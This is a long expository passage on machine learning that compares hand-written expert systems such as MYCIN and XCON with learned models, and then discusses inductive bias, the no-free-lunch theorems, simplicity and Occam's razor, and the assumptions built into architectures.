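William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, put the system's explanations to a harder test when he tried to teach medical students with them. His tutoring program, GUIDON, used MYCIN's rules as its course material. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), he reports that he was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student.

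His main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN can print this rule when somebody asks, but the rule doesn't include the reason for it. Tetracycline settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows this can see why the rule has an age limit and when to break it. If a child were dying of an infection that no other available drug could cure, most doctors would prescribe tetracycline despite the risk to the teeth.

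Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that when he joined the project in 1975, he understood every word of the tetracycline rule but could not see why it was correct. He had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later decided it would have been more accurate to label them as the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

Clancey found that experts often could not justify rules that they believed and followed, or did so only slowly and tentatively. He thinks the steps behind a rule drop out because they are the same for every patient. For example, a doctor has to check each child's age before prescribing tetracycline, but doesn't have to check again that the drug settles in bones. A program that went through every step would do more computation and give the same prescription.

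Adding the reasons is also hard because a causal explanation has no natural end. One could go on from black teeth to how the drug binds in bone, and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey proposes stopping once the explanation reaches something the listener already understands, so the right explanation depends on the listener as well as the rule. For most people, it can stop at black teeth, because they already understand why those are undesirable.

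Some rules need no causal explanation because they follow from a definition or are common knowledge, such as MYCIN's rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Clancey found the lack of a causal explanation most serious in rules about how diseases develop.

The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. For each goal, the program tried rules in the order people had entered them. A rule involving alcoholism happened to be entered before one involving steroids, so MYCIN could ask about alcoholism first for no medical reason. A student who copied the order of the questions would have learned only the order in which the rules were entered.

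In another of Clancey's examples, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times. According to the replies, the answer is needed to determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed, which is needed to determine whether the patient has received steroids, which is needed to identify the organism causing the meningitis. Each reply accurately describes the next step in the chain, but the medical reasoning runs the other way, since steroids suppress the immune system and that makes certain infections more likely. The printed explanation leaves out the probable purpose of the two intermediate rules, which is to save questions. A doctor who answers that the patient's defences are normal does not then have to answer a question about steroids.

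Clancey wrote a small program to show what was missing. In the usual course of an infection, an organism enters the body, travels to some site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Clancey linked each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to one or more of these steps. For a rule connecting alcoholism with a particular bacterium, the new program could explain that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. That explanation is much closer to what a teacher would say, but Clancey had to add the causal knowledge himself because the rules didn't contain it.

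Written rules therefore share some of learned models' problems with justification, but a student can ask a written rule's author to explain it. When a learning program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, the rule had no author, so doctors had to work out where it came from.

### Thousands of rules at once

MYCIN had a few hundred rules, and XCON grew to many times that size. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began XCON in the late 1970s under the name R1, and the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980 to check customers' orders. XCON added any missing parts and worked out how the cabinets, boards and cables should fit together.

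Unlike MYCIN, XCON chained forwards. It began with the parts in the customer's order, looked for a rule whose conditions they met, and carried out that rule's action, such as attaching a disk drive to a cable. That changed the facts, which allowed other rules to run, and the process repeated until the computer was complete.

*R1* (McDermott, 1982) includes a rule for attaching a disk drive that has a single port, or connection point. Most of the rule's conditions are predictable, such as that the cable has room for another drive. But one requires that no drive with two ports is still waiting for a place, which has no bearing on whether the single-port drive will fit. This condition presumably ensures that the program deals with two-port drives first. A reader can understand every word of the rule and still not see why the condition is there, because its purpose depends on what other rules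 do.

Rules could also affect each other without any visible connection. When several rules applied at once, XCON generally chose the one with the more specific conditions. By adding a rule for a special case, a programmer could therefore stop an older, more general rule from running in that case without changing the older rule's text.

With a few hundred rules, a programmer might keep such effects in mind. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that by 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week, as Digital brought out new products. The rules formed more than 19 million pairs, so nobody could check each change against everything it might affect. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

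Digital responded by rewriting the system in a new language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). Developers now had to state what part each rule played in solving the problem, which they had previously left implicit in conditions like the one about two-port drives. Clancey had come to a similar view at Stanford. He recalls that his colleagues stopped thinking of rules as separate items they could change independently, and began to design and maintain the collection as a whole.

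Each of XCON's rules was about as readable as MYCIN's, but to predict what the program would do with an order, you had to know how thousands of rules would interact. In practice, the easiest way to find out was probably to run the program, as people do with neural networks. This matters when comparing rule-based systems with learned models, because people often take "rule-based" to mean "readable".

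Learning from examples removes the work of editing rules, but maintenance can still be a problem for people who need to understand the result. Bloomfield found that adding one case to the training set could make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different tree that tested attributes the old one had ignored. Anyone who had understood the old tree would then have to study the new one from scratch.

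### The soybean rules, checked ten years later

The soybean experiment, which Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky first published in 1980, is a useful case for judging how much readability helps, because both the experts' rules and the learned rules were readable. A decade later, Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham had difficulty repeating their analysis, as she explains in notes that Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*.

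According to her notes, the 307 training cases and 376 test cases in Michie's account cover 19 diseases, and the 1980 paper left out four of those diseases, which reduced the numbers to 290 and 340.

The induced rules used only "and" and "or", but the researchers needed a richer notation to write down what the pathologists told them. For example, a pathologist wanted mouldy seeds to count towards downy mildew in September and October, but to be irrelevant earlier in the year. For bacterial pustule, the researchers could give August full weight, July and September 0.8, and June 0.6. Michalski and colleagues point out that one could in principle rewrite any logical condition using only "and" and "or", but the result might be very long and look nothing like what the expert had said. The extra notation made the rules more complicated, but the researchers used it to keep them recognizable to a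 pathologist.

The induced rules' large lead nearly disappeared when a case counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. But the pathologists' rules produced slightly longer lists, averaging 2.9 diseases per case against 2.6 for the induced rules. They also gave no diagnosis in 2.1 percent of cases, which never happened with the induced rules.

Edwards's copy of the test data contained contradictions. In 144 cases, the stem was recorded as normal but the plant was recorded as having fallen over, which counts as a stem abnormality. In 39 others, the record listed no stem cankers but gave a colour for them. She got another soybean file from Michalski's group and compared the two. Most of the 144 contradictions disappeared if she assumed that someone had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no".

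Edwards also found problems in two of the experts' rules. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases of the disease in her data had above-normal rainfall, and the other data file also linked the disease to above-normal rainfall. Someone had probably reversed a sign. The experts' rule for phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or higher rainfall, whereas the induced rule required normal or lower. One data file matched the experts' rule and the other matched the induced rule, so she could not tell which was right.

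These errors do not seem to have decided the outcome. When Edwards corrected the contradictions and retested the experts' rules, the average share of cases they identified rose from 82.9 to 83.0 percent. The main effect was to remove 73 false diagnoses of brown stem rot. However, she could not reproduce the published results by hand, even for simple rules, and her file may not have been the one Michalski and Chilausky used. I would not expect a few wrong codes to reverse the induced rules' advantage, because it is large, but nobody has confirmed the exact figures.

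The two rules for purple seed stain show that a readable form guarantees little. Michalski and colleagues print a short description of the disease, presumably from the pathologists, with three conditions: the month is September or October, the seed is abnormal, and the seed is purple. A pathologist can easily justify this description, because the fungus that causes the disease discolours the seed coat, which gives the disease its name.

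The induced rule also mentions purple seeds, but only in the longer of its two lists of conditions. That list also requires that the plant is of normal height, the plants stand normally in the field, and the damage is minor. A plant can have purple seed stain without being of normal height. The height condition is probably there because it helped separate these plants from others in the training data that disease had stunted. It is as easy to read as "the seed is purple", but its justification depends on which other plants were in the training data.

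A plant with normal leaves and full-sized seeds that are covered in grey mould, but not purple at all, meets all three conditions in the shorter list, so that list scores 1. PLANT/ds combines the scores a and b of the two lists as a + b − ab, which equals 1 whenever either score is 1. The program would therefore give purple seed stain the highest possible score for a plant with no purple on it. This hardly ever mattered on the 340 test cases, and a farmer with similar plants would have been better off with the induced rules. It would become a risk if a new disease made seeds mouldy without harming the leaves.

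### A hand-built system that held its own

Published comparisons may exaggerate how often learned models outperform expert systems. Ben-David and Frank, in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, point out that companies seldom pay to build both kinds of system for one task, and that failures are rarely published. They compared 36 learned models with an expert system that a leading Israeli financial institution used to score consumer loans. They had 390 of its decisions and the correct score for each, and used ten-fold cross-validation and the default settings of a standard software package.

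There were ten possible scores. The expert system got 43.3 percent exactly right, which put it 21st out of 37. The best learned model got 48.7 percent, but no model beat the expert system by a statistically significant margin.

The expert system rose to third place when Ben-David and Frank used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for correct guesses made by chance. If a model is right in a share p of cases and would be right in a share c by chance, given how often it assigns each score, then kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). One of the learned models, a decision stump (a tree with a single question), was right in 47.7 percent of cases, more often than the expert system. But with one question it can use only a few of the ten scores, so it mostly predicts common ones. Its published kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.31 for the expert system. These kappas imply that the stump would have been right by chance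 in about 29 percent of cases, and the expert system in about 18 percent.

The learned models did better when the researchers treated the scores as numbers and measured how far off each prediction was. Seven of them then significantly beat the expert system, and the best had an average error about a fifth smaller. Ben-David and Frank give more weight to the first comparison, because the scores are grades and the distance between two grades has no exact meaning. That seems too generous to the expert system. Counting only exact matches treats a prediction one grade off as no better than one eight grades off, and a lender would surely care about the difference.

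The sample was also small. The expert system's accuracy has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real five-point advantage for a learned model. The study does show that someone who runs standard learning programs on a few hundred cases, without tuning them, cannot count on beating a carefully built set of rules.

### Chess and X-ray reports

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible moves and judges the positions it reaches. For years it judged them with a formula that its developers had written and tuned by hand, with separate terms for features such as the safety of the king, the pawn structure and how freely the pieces could move. A user could print the terms and see which of them favoured White.

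In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could judge positions in place of the written formula. In 60,000 fast test games against the version with the formula, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63 percent of the points, an advantage of about 93 points on chess's Elo rating scale. In a second test of 40,000 games on more powerful hardware settings, the advantage was 89 points. Stockfish 12, released that September, was the first official version to include the network.

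The developers kept the written formula for a while, mainly for positions where one side was so far ahead that a quick, rough evaluation was enough. By July 2023 it added only about 2 Elo points and took up about a quarter of the program's code, so they deleted it. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without it. The program no longer has a term for king safety that a player can look up, but it can still estimate how much each piece contributes to the network's evaluation by removing the piece and running the network again.

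However, the network learned chess with help from people. Its first versions learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had scored using a search several moves deep and the written formula that the network later replaced. The search is still a conventional program, with many rules that people wrote about which moves to examine and which to skip.

Researchers at Stanford wrote a program that labelled radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, using lists of phrases for each condition and rules for recognizing negation and doubt, so that "no sign of pneumonia" would not count as pneumonia. In *CheXbert*, Smit and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to reproduce the program's labels on a large collection of reports, then trained it further on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. They tested both systems on 687 reports from another hospital's collection, using the F1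 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the conditions and raises few false alarms. The written rules scored 0.743, the trained model 0.798, and a radiologist 0.805.

With the rules, the researchers did not have to pay radiologists to label the whole collection. The rules were also easier to correct, which the score does not measure. If the program misses a phrase, a programmer can add it to the list that afternoon, whereas correcting the trained model means finding or making examples and checking that the new training has not damaged anything else.

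Written rules are strongest when the correct answer depends on a decision people have just made. When Digital announced a new disk drive, its engineers knew which cable it needed before any customer had ordered one, and could add that rule to XCON the same day. A learning program would have had to wait for examples. Similarly, when a new law forbids a certain kind of loan, a bank can write a rule against it immediately, whereas a program that learned from the bank's past decisions would be learning from loans the bank may no longer make.

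## Why learning from examples needs assumptions that the data do not supply

PLANT/ds describes a soybean plant with 41 descriptors. Even if each descriptor had only two values, there would be about 2.2 trillion possible plants. The induction program learned its rules from a few hundred, so anything those rules imply about the other plants goes beyond the data. Philosophers asked what could justify such a step long before learning programs existed.

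### Hume and Goodman

When people expect new cases to resemble old ones, they assume that nature is uniform. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that any justification of this assumption would be circular. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic cannot prove that nature is uniform, because we can suppose without contradiction that it will change tomorrow. Experience cannot show it either, since anyone who argues that nature will stay uniform because it always has been is already relying on the kind of inference that Hume questioned.

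Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1954 that even if we assume past patterns will continue, we still have to decide which ones. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined from 2100 onwards.

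### A learner with no preferences

Tom Mitchell brought the problem into machine learning in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Buntine (1990), in *Myths and Legends in Learning Classification Rules*, credits him with the field's first clear statement of it. Mitchell argued that if a learner's hypothesis space contains every possible function, and the learner has no preference among the functions that fit the data, it can only look up its training cases.

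Suppose a learner must recognize powdery mildew from three yes/no features: whether it is August or September, whether there is mildew on the upper leaf surface, and whether the weather has been dry. These features distinguish eight kinds of plant, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from plants to yes/no answers. The learner has labels for five of the eight kinds.

| August or September | Mildew on upper surface | Dry weather | Powdery mildew? |
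|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |

Eight functions fit the labels, one for each way of filling in the three question marks. For each unlabelled plant, four of these functions give "yes" and four give "no", so the learner has no basis for an answer. Each new label halves the number of functions, but those that remain are still evenly split on every unlabelled plant. Even after seven labels, the two remaining functions give different answers for the eighth plant.

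Suppose the learner can only return conjunctions, which are rules that join conditions with "and". For each of the three features, a conjunction can require it, require its absence or ignore it. This gives 27 rules, plus one that always answers "no". The two "yes" plants differ in the weather, so the rule cannot include a condition on weather. It must require August or September, because the "no" plant in the third row has mildew at another time of year. It must also require mildew, because the "no" plant in the fourth row has none. Only one rule remains, "August or September, and mildew on the upper surface", and it gives "no" for all three unlabelled plants.

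The five labels are the same in both cases, and they do not support the restriction to conjunctions. If one of the other seven functions is the true one, the restricted learner will be wrong about at least one plant, and it could not return the right function even with all eight labels. A learner with a milder bias would keep all 256 functions but prefer the shortest rule that fits. It would pick the same rule from these five labels, but further labels could still lead it to a different one.

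### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert generalized this even split in a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem. When there are two possible labels, every learner has an average error of exactly one half on inputs outside the training data, if the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the inputs.

The mildew example shows this. The conjunction learner answers "no" for all three unlabelled plants. Across the eight remaining functions, it makes no mistakes once, one mistake three times, two mistakes three times and three mistakes once, for an average of 1.5 out of three. Every other learner has the same tally, including one that answers "yes" for all three.

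The key to the proof is that when every function has equal weight, the training data carry no information about any other input (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*). For any input outside the training data, each function can be paired with the one that differs from it only on that input. Both functions produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for both and is right about exactly one.

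Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average when every possible way of labelling the inputs gets equal weight. On this average, cross-validation is no better than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the model with the worst validation score. This result sounds absurd because equal weights amount to assuming that each input's label is set by a coin toss. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under equal weights, a green sky would be just as likely tomorrow as a blue one, even if people had seen a blue sky for a thousand years.

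Wolpert knew about this objection. He claimed only that nobody can prove one algorithm better than another without making assumptions about the world, not that algorithms perform equally well in practice. He argued that anyone who prefers unequal weights has to justify them, since as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify his choice too, and that he gives no good reason for equal weights or for thinking that learning problems come from any distribution at all.

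A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014) contains a version without this weakness. Every learner does badly on at least one task that another learner does perfectly, so the result does not depend on averaging over tasks. More exactly, if the training sample covers no more than half of the possible inputs, the learner's expected error on some task is at least 25 percent, counting all inputs, including those in the training data.

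The proof still uses an average as an intermediate step. Suppose all inputs are equally common. At least half of them are missing from the training data, and on those the learner is wrong half the time, averaged over all labellings. Its error over all inputs, averaged the same way, is therefore at least a quarter, so its error must be at least a quarter for some labelling. A second learner that ignores its data and always returns that labelling makes no mistakes on it.

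This version does not assume equal weights, but its conclusion is much weaker, because the task a learner fails on may never come up.

### The reply from simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter, like Goldblum and colleagues, reject the common claim that these theorems prove every problem needs an algorithm designed for it. They argue that the tasks people care about have structure, unlike a random sample of functions, so one general bias towards structure could serve for very different problems.

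Both papers measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints a given string of bits. A very short program can print a million ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is usually about a million bits long, because it has to contain the results themselves. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Giving every task equal weight therefore puts almost all the weight on tasks without any structure.

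Goldblum and colleagues derive their own no-free-lunch theorem from this. On a large data set with random labels, it is very unlikely that any classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on its training data.

Goldblum and colleagues then show that real labels differ from random ones by using trained networks to compress them. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, that label can be stored in about log₂(1/p) bits. One of ten equally common labels takes 3.3 bits without a model, but only 0.15 if the model gives it a probability of 90 percent. The total must also include the size of the model, because nobody could decode the labels without it. Even so, they greatly compressed the labels of the CIFAR photographs and of most of the tabular datasets they tried. Such compression would be almost impossible with random labels.

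In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner for a compressible world. It gives every program a weight that halves with each additional bit of length, and predicts by combining the programs that reproduce the data so far. The method is called universal induction because its weights favour short programs of every kind, whatever the subject. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if tasks occur with roughly these weights, some algorithm has an average error below one half. The result is "extremely weak", as they say, because the whole advantage in their proof comes from a single simple function, which answers "yes" to everything.

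They also propose an algorithm that returns the simplest function consistent with the training data. Its success depends heavily on which training data it gets. In their example, the inputs are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the right answer is the first bit. If the training data are the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest consistent function is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the training strings were picked by coin toss, the algorithm would very probably find the right rule.

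### A guarantee for short descriptions

Simplicity also gives a guarantee like the one for validation scores, but this one applies to the training error. Suppose a model has a description of K bits in a language fixed beforehand, and there are n training cases, drawn independently from the same source as future cases. Then with probability at least 1 − d, the model's true error exceeds its training error by at most

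√( (K·ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n) )

The derivation follows the earlier one for k models, which gave each model an equal share of the failure probability d. Here, a model with a K-bit description gets a share of d·2⁻ᴷ, so models with shorter descriptions get larger shares. As long as no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most d. Setting the one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound, exp(−2ne²), equal to the model's share and solving for e gives the formula. The formula holds for every model in the language at once, so it still applies if the team chooses a model after seeing the training data.

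For a model that takes 1,000 bits, about 140 characters of code, with 50,000 training cases and d = 0.01, the top of the fraction is 693 + 4.6, or about 698. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.084. With 99 percent confidence, the true error is at most 8.4 percentage points above the training error. A network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, and the formula gives a maximum gap of nearly 1,500 percentage points, which is useless. The bound can therefore help with a large network only if someone finds a much shorter description of the trained network.

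### Experiments on networks' preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether networks prefer simple functions even on tasks their designers did not have in mind. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per entry, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Such networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong together, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. The networks still predicted well. The researchers then compressed the networks and calculated bounds of the kind above, which accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on test data.

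They also measured the probabilities that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to sequences of whole numbers. They generated the sequences from arithmetic expressions and defined a sequence's complexity by the shortest expression that generates it. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability fell exponentially as complexity increased, and the largest version of GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

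GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, which presumably contains many simple sequences. The researchers therefore repeated the test on an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. They used ten-symbol sequences made by repeating a shorter pattern, and measured complexity by the pattern's length. The untrained network was exponentially more likely to produce the simpler sequences, and training strengthened this preference.

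The untrained network's preference cannot have come from data, so it is good evidence that some bias towards simplicity comes from the network's design. But repetition is only one kind of simplicity. A short program can print the digits of pi, which do not repeat, and the experiment gives no reason to think that an untrained network would favour them. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers cannot carry out many simple algorithms, because they do only a limited amount of computation for each input.

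In another experiment, they averaged the outputs of a small image network and a large one, and penalized reliance on the large one. When the networks were used separately, the small one did better on the CIFAR photographs and the large one did better on ImageNet, while the combination did well on both. They conclude that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can replace a specialist's choice between models.

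### Simplicity depends on the language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A program in one language will run in another if you add an interpreter, which has the same length for every program, so a string's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant. This is the usual reason for treating the choice of language as unimportant. The constant is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but it may not be for the tasks that learners face. If the 1,000-bit model above needed a 10,000-bit interpreter in another language, its guaranteed gap would grow from 8.4 points to 28. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the choice of language can matter a good deal for short strings, including their example with sixteen inputs. They expect the problem to disappear with more than about a thousand inputs, provided the language is a natural one.

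Goodman's example casts doubt on the notion of "natural". Suppose a language has basic words for "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if first examined before 2100, green otherwise), but none for green or blue. In that language, "all emeralds are grue" is short, while saying "all emeralds are green" requires mentioning the year 2100. A learner that uses this language and prefers short descriptions will therefore predict that emeralds first examined in 2100 or later are blue.

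Buntine made a similar objection to an influential mathematical defence of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. According to that defence, a simple hypothesis that fits the data is probably close to the truth, because any language has few short descriptions and one of them is unlikely to fit by luck. This holds for any ordering by simplicity, as long as it is fixed in advance. Buntine accepts the mathematics but points out that nothing guarantees that a simple hypothesis will fit. He compares using a badly chosen ordering to a drunk looking for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there, when he lost them down the road.

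Accepting an approximation does not remove this difficulty. With 100 kinds of case, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. If an approximation may be wrong on at most ten kinds, Buntine estimates that a set containing an approximation to every function would need at least 2⁹⁰ members. Counting all the functions within ten errors of a given one lowers that bound to about 2⁵⁶. Even then, most functions would have no approximation with a description much shorter than 56 bits, while a complete list of a function's answers takes only 100 bits.

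Goldblum and colleagues answer part of this objection by showing experimentally that models with short descriptions in an ordinary programming language fit many data sets. But their evidence comes from past data sets, and expecting the next one to be compressible requires the inference that Hume questioned. People also tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, and to record the features they think matter. Buntine, citing Michie, suggests that Occam's razor works in practice mostly because people are good at picking the key attributes and a suitable way to represent a problem. If he is right, some of the simplicity in those data sets is there because people knew which features to include.

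### No program can learn every pattern

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves limits on general-purpose learning without putting weights on tasks. In his simplest setting, a learner predicts each digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones before seeing it. The learner succeeds if all its predictions are correct from some point on.

Every method succeeds on infinitely many sequences but fails on far more. If a method eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, its predictions after the last mistake determine the rest of that sequence, so each finite beginning allows only one success. One could list all the finite beginnings, and therefore all the successes. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, so the method fails on most of them.

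No program can learn every sequence, even if we assume, as a believer in simplicity might, that nature produces only sequences that some program could generate and that we could list. For any program that predicts, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every bit wrong, but another program can generate the sequence because the predictor is itself a program. Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963.

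Belot shows that no learning method is best. Switching between any two methods after each mistake gives a combined method that learns everything either of them learns. Any method can therefore be improved by combining it with one that learns a sequence it misses. Every method also has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite and succeeds only where the original fails. Belot gets similar results for learners that give probabilities, and for an easier standard that allows infinitely many mistakes as long as they become increasingly rare.

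Any learner that runs on a computer will miss some computable pattern. Solomonoff's learner does learn to predict every sequence whose probabilities a program could compute, but no program can compute its predictions exactly. A program can only approximate them, and we can never know how close the approximation is.

These results rule out a universal learner in the strict sense, but they barely weaken the claim that simplicity works on real data. The sequence that defeats a predictor is constructed to do so, and we have no reason to expect one like it in hospital records. Belot agrees that learning becomes easy under strong enough assumptions. For example, if every bit is an independent toss of the same biased coin, a learner can estimate the bias by counting. Belot describes choosing a learning method as betting on what the world is like.

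### Guarantees relative to a chosen bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that some learning methods can be better justified than others, even though every method relies on assumptions. They think the no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that takes in data and returns a model, whereas most standard algorithms also need people to supply a hypothesis space. People make the assumption when they choose that space, and given their choice, it is possible to prove that some methods are better than others.

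Their main example is the method that returns the function with the fewest training errors. For a finite hypothesis space of F functions and n training cases, its expected error exceeds that of the best function in the space by at most √( ln F / (2n) ), whatever the source of the data. If the space consists of the conjunctions of 41 yes/no features, F is about 3⁴¹. With 10,000 cases the bound is then 4.7 percentage points, so on average the learner will do nearly as well as the best conjunction. If the space contains every function of the 41 features, the bound is far above 100 percent and guarantees nothing, as Mitchell's argument would suggest.

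A method that returns the function with the most training errors, rather than the fewest, has a matching guarantee that it will do nearly as badly as the worst function in the space. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think it is misleading to call the two methods equally justified, and they say the same about cross-validation and its opposite.

This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If the labels are coin tosses, every conjunction, even the best, will be wrong about half the time. The guarantee still holds, but a function close to the best one is then no better than guessing. The guarantee is useful only if the hypothesis space contains a good function, and the theory cannot show that it does.

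Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the same approach to defend a limited form of Occam's razor. He applies it to whole hypothesis spaces instead of individual functions, and measures their simplicity by VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the space can label in every possible way. For conjunctions of three features, the VC dimension is 3. The inputs 011, 101 and 110 show that it is at least 3, because each lacks a different feature, and including that feature in the conjunction labels that input "no" without changing the labels of the other two. The space of all 256 functions has VC dimension 8.

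A lower VC dimension gives a better guarantee from the same amount of data, which is a reason to prefer simple spaces. But the guarantee only compares the learner with the best function in the space, and a very simple space may not contain a good one. The learner is certain to match the best function only if the space contains a single function, which leaves nothing to learn. In Sterkenburg's view, prior knowledge therefore has to limit how simple the space can be.

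This defence works best where people choose the hypothesis space deliberately. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that it applies less clearly to deep neural networks, where the method is hard to separate from the bias. It also does not solve Hume's problem. Someone may justify a hypothesis space by earlier experience, but learning from that experience also required assumptions.

### Bias without domain knowledge

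Much of this dispute comes from treating "a learner needs bias" and "a learner needs domain knowledge" as the same claim. Mitchell's argument and the no-free-lunch theorems establish only the first. Goldblum and colleagues do not deny it, since a preference for short descriptions is a bias. But stating that preference requires no knowledge of soybeans, chess or loans. The networks that predicted airline delays were designed for photographs, so their success cannot have come from their designers' knowledge of air travel.

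A general bias may do worse than a specialized one. Buntine accepts that universal learners exist in a loose sense, citing humans as proof, but he thinks an algorithm adapted to its application can always outperform them. No theorem about all possible tasks can show how large that advantage is on a particular task, or how much extra data would offset it.

Domain knowledge can also enter unnoticed. Restricting the mildew learner to conjunctions took no knowledge of plants, but choosing its three features did.

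## Where assumptions enter a learning system

Choosing the features is only the first way people's assumptions shape what a program learns. When the team trains a network to identify soybean diseases from photographs, every decision, from the camera to the last training step, makes some generalizations easier to reach than others. This includes decisions that nobody thinks of as assumptions.

### Inputs and labels

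Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give an example of how the choice of inputs affects what a learner concludes. The learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It has seen a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. If it works from size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. If it works from shape, it concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit the two blocks, but only the second is right about a small blue sphere. Without data on shape, the learner could not have expressed the right rule. Similarly, a team that photographs only leaves assumes that every disease it cares about shows on the leaves.

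The labels also carry assumptions. If the team labels each photograph with one of 17 disease names, it assumes that every plant has exactly one of those diseases. The network will then assign one of those names even to a healthy plant or a plant with two diseases. The team also assumes that the label records what it wants to know. This was false of the pneumonia records, where "survived" meant "survived with the treatment the hospital gave".

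Next, someone has to turn the inputs into numbers. If the team also records the month as a number from 1 to 12, December and January end up as far apart as possible. If it uses twelve separate yes/no inputs, no month is closer to any other, so a simple model can't use cases from July and September to learn about August. If it places the months around a circle, neighbouring months are always close. A program could convert any of these encodings into the others, but a learner will generalize differently from each.

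### What a convolution assumes

The architecture determines which functions the network can compute. Suppose each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The first layer turns these numbers into 16 maps, each 32 by 32, or 16,384 numbers in total. In a dense layer, every output has its own weight for every input, so it has 3,072 × 16,384 = 50,331,648 weights.

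A convolution does the same job with 432. Each output depends only on the 3 × 3 patch of pixels around its own position, which takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. Every position in a map uses the same 27, and there are 16 maps. (Both counts leave out the constant that each unit adds.)

The saving rests on two assumptions about images. Limiting each output to a patch, without sharing weights, would reduce the count to 16,384 × 27 = 442,368. This assumes that a useful first step is to look for small patterns, such as the edge of a spot, which later layers can combine into larger ones. Sharing the weights divides the count by another 1,024, the number of positions, and assumes that a pattern is worth detecting in the same way wherever it appears. That is reasonable for leaf spots but less so for chest X-rays, where a pale patch in the middle is usually the heart and the same patch further out may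 be pneumonia.

A dense layer can compute everything the convolution can, but it would have to learn from the data that nearly all of its 50 million weights should be zero and that the rest should repeat from one position to the next.

An architecture also has biases that counting its weights won't reveal. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, measure some of them with a test from cognitive psychology. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and must name a green circle. The examples don't show whether colour or shape determines the name, so the answer reveals which feature the learner favours. People tend to go by shape and answer "fep". Then the learner also sees a purple diamond called a "fep". Since diamonds can now have either name, a learner that looks for a rule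 will conclude that colour determines the name and answer "dax". The new example doesn't help a learner that goes by overall similarity, because a purple diamond shares neither colour nor shape with a green circle.

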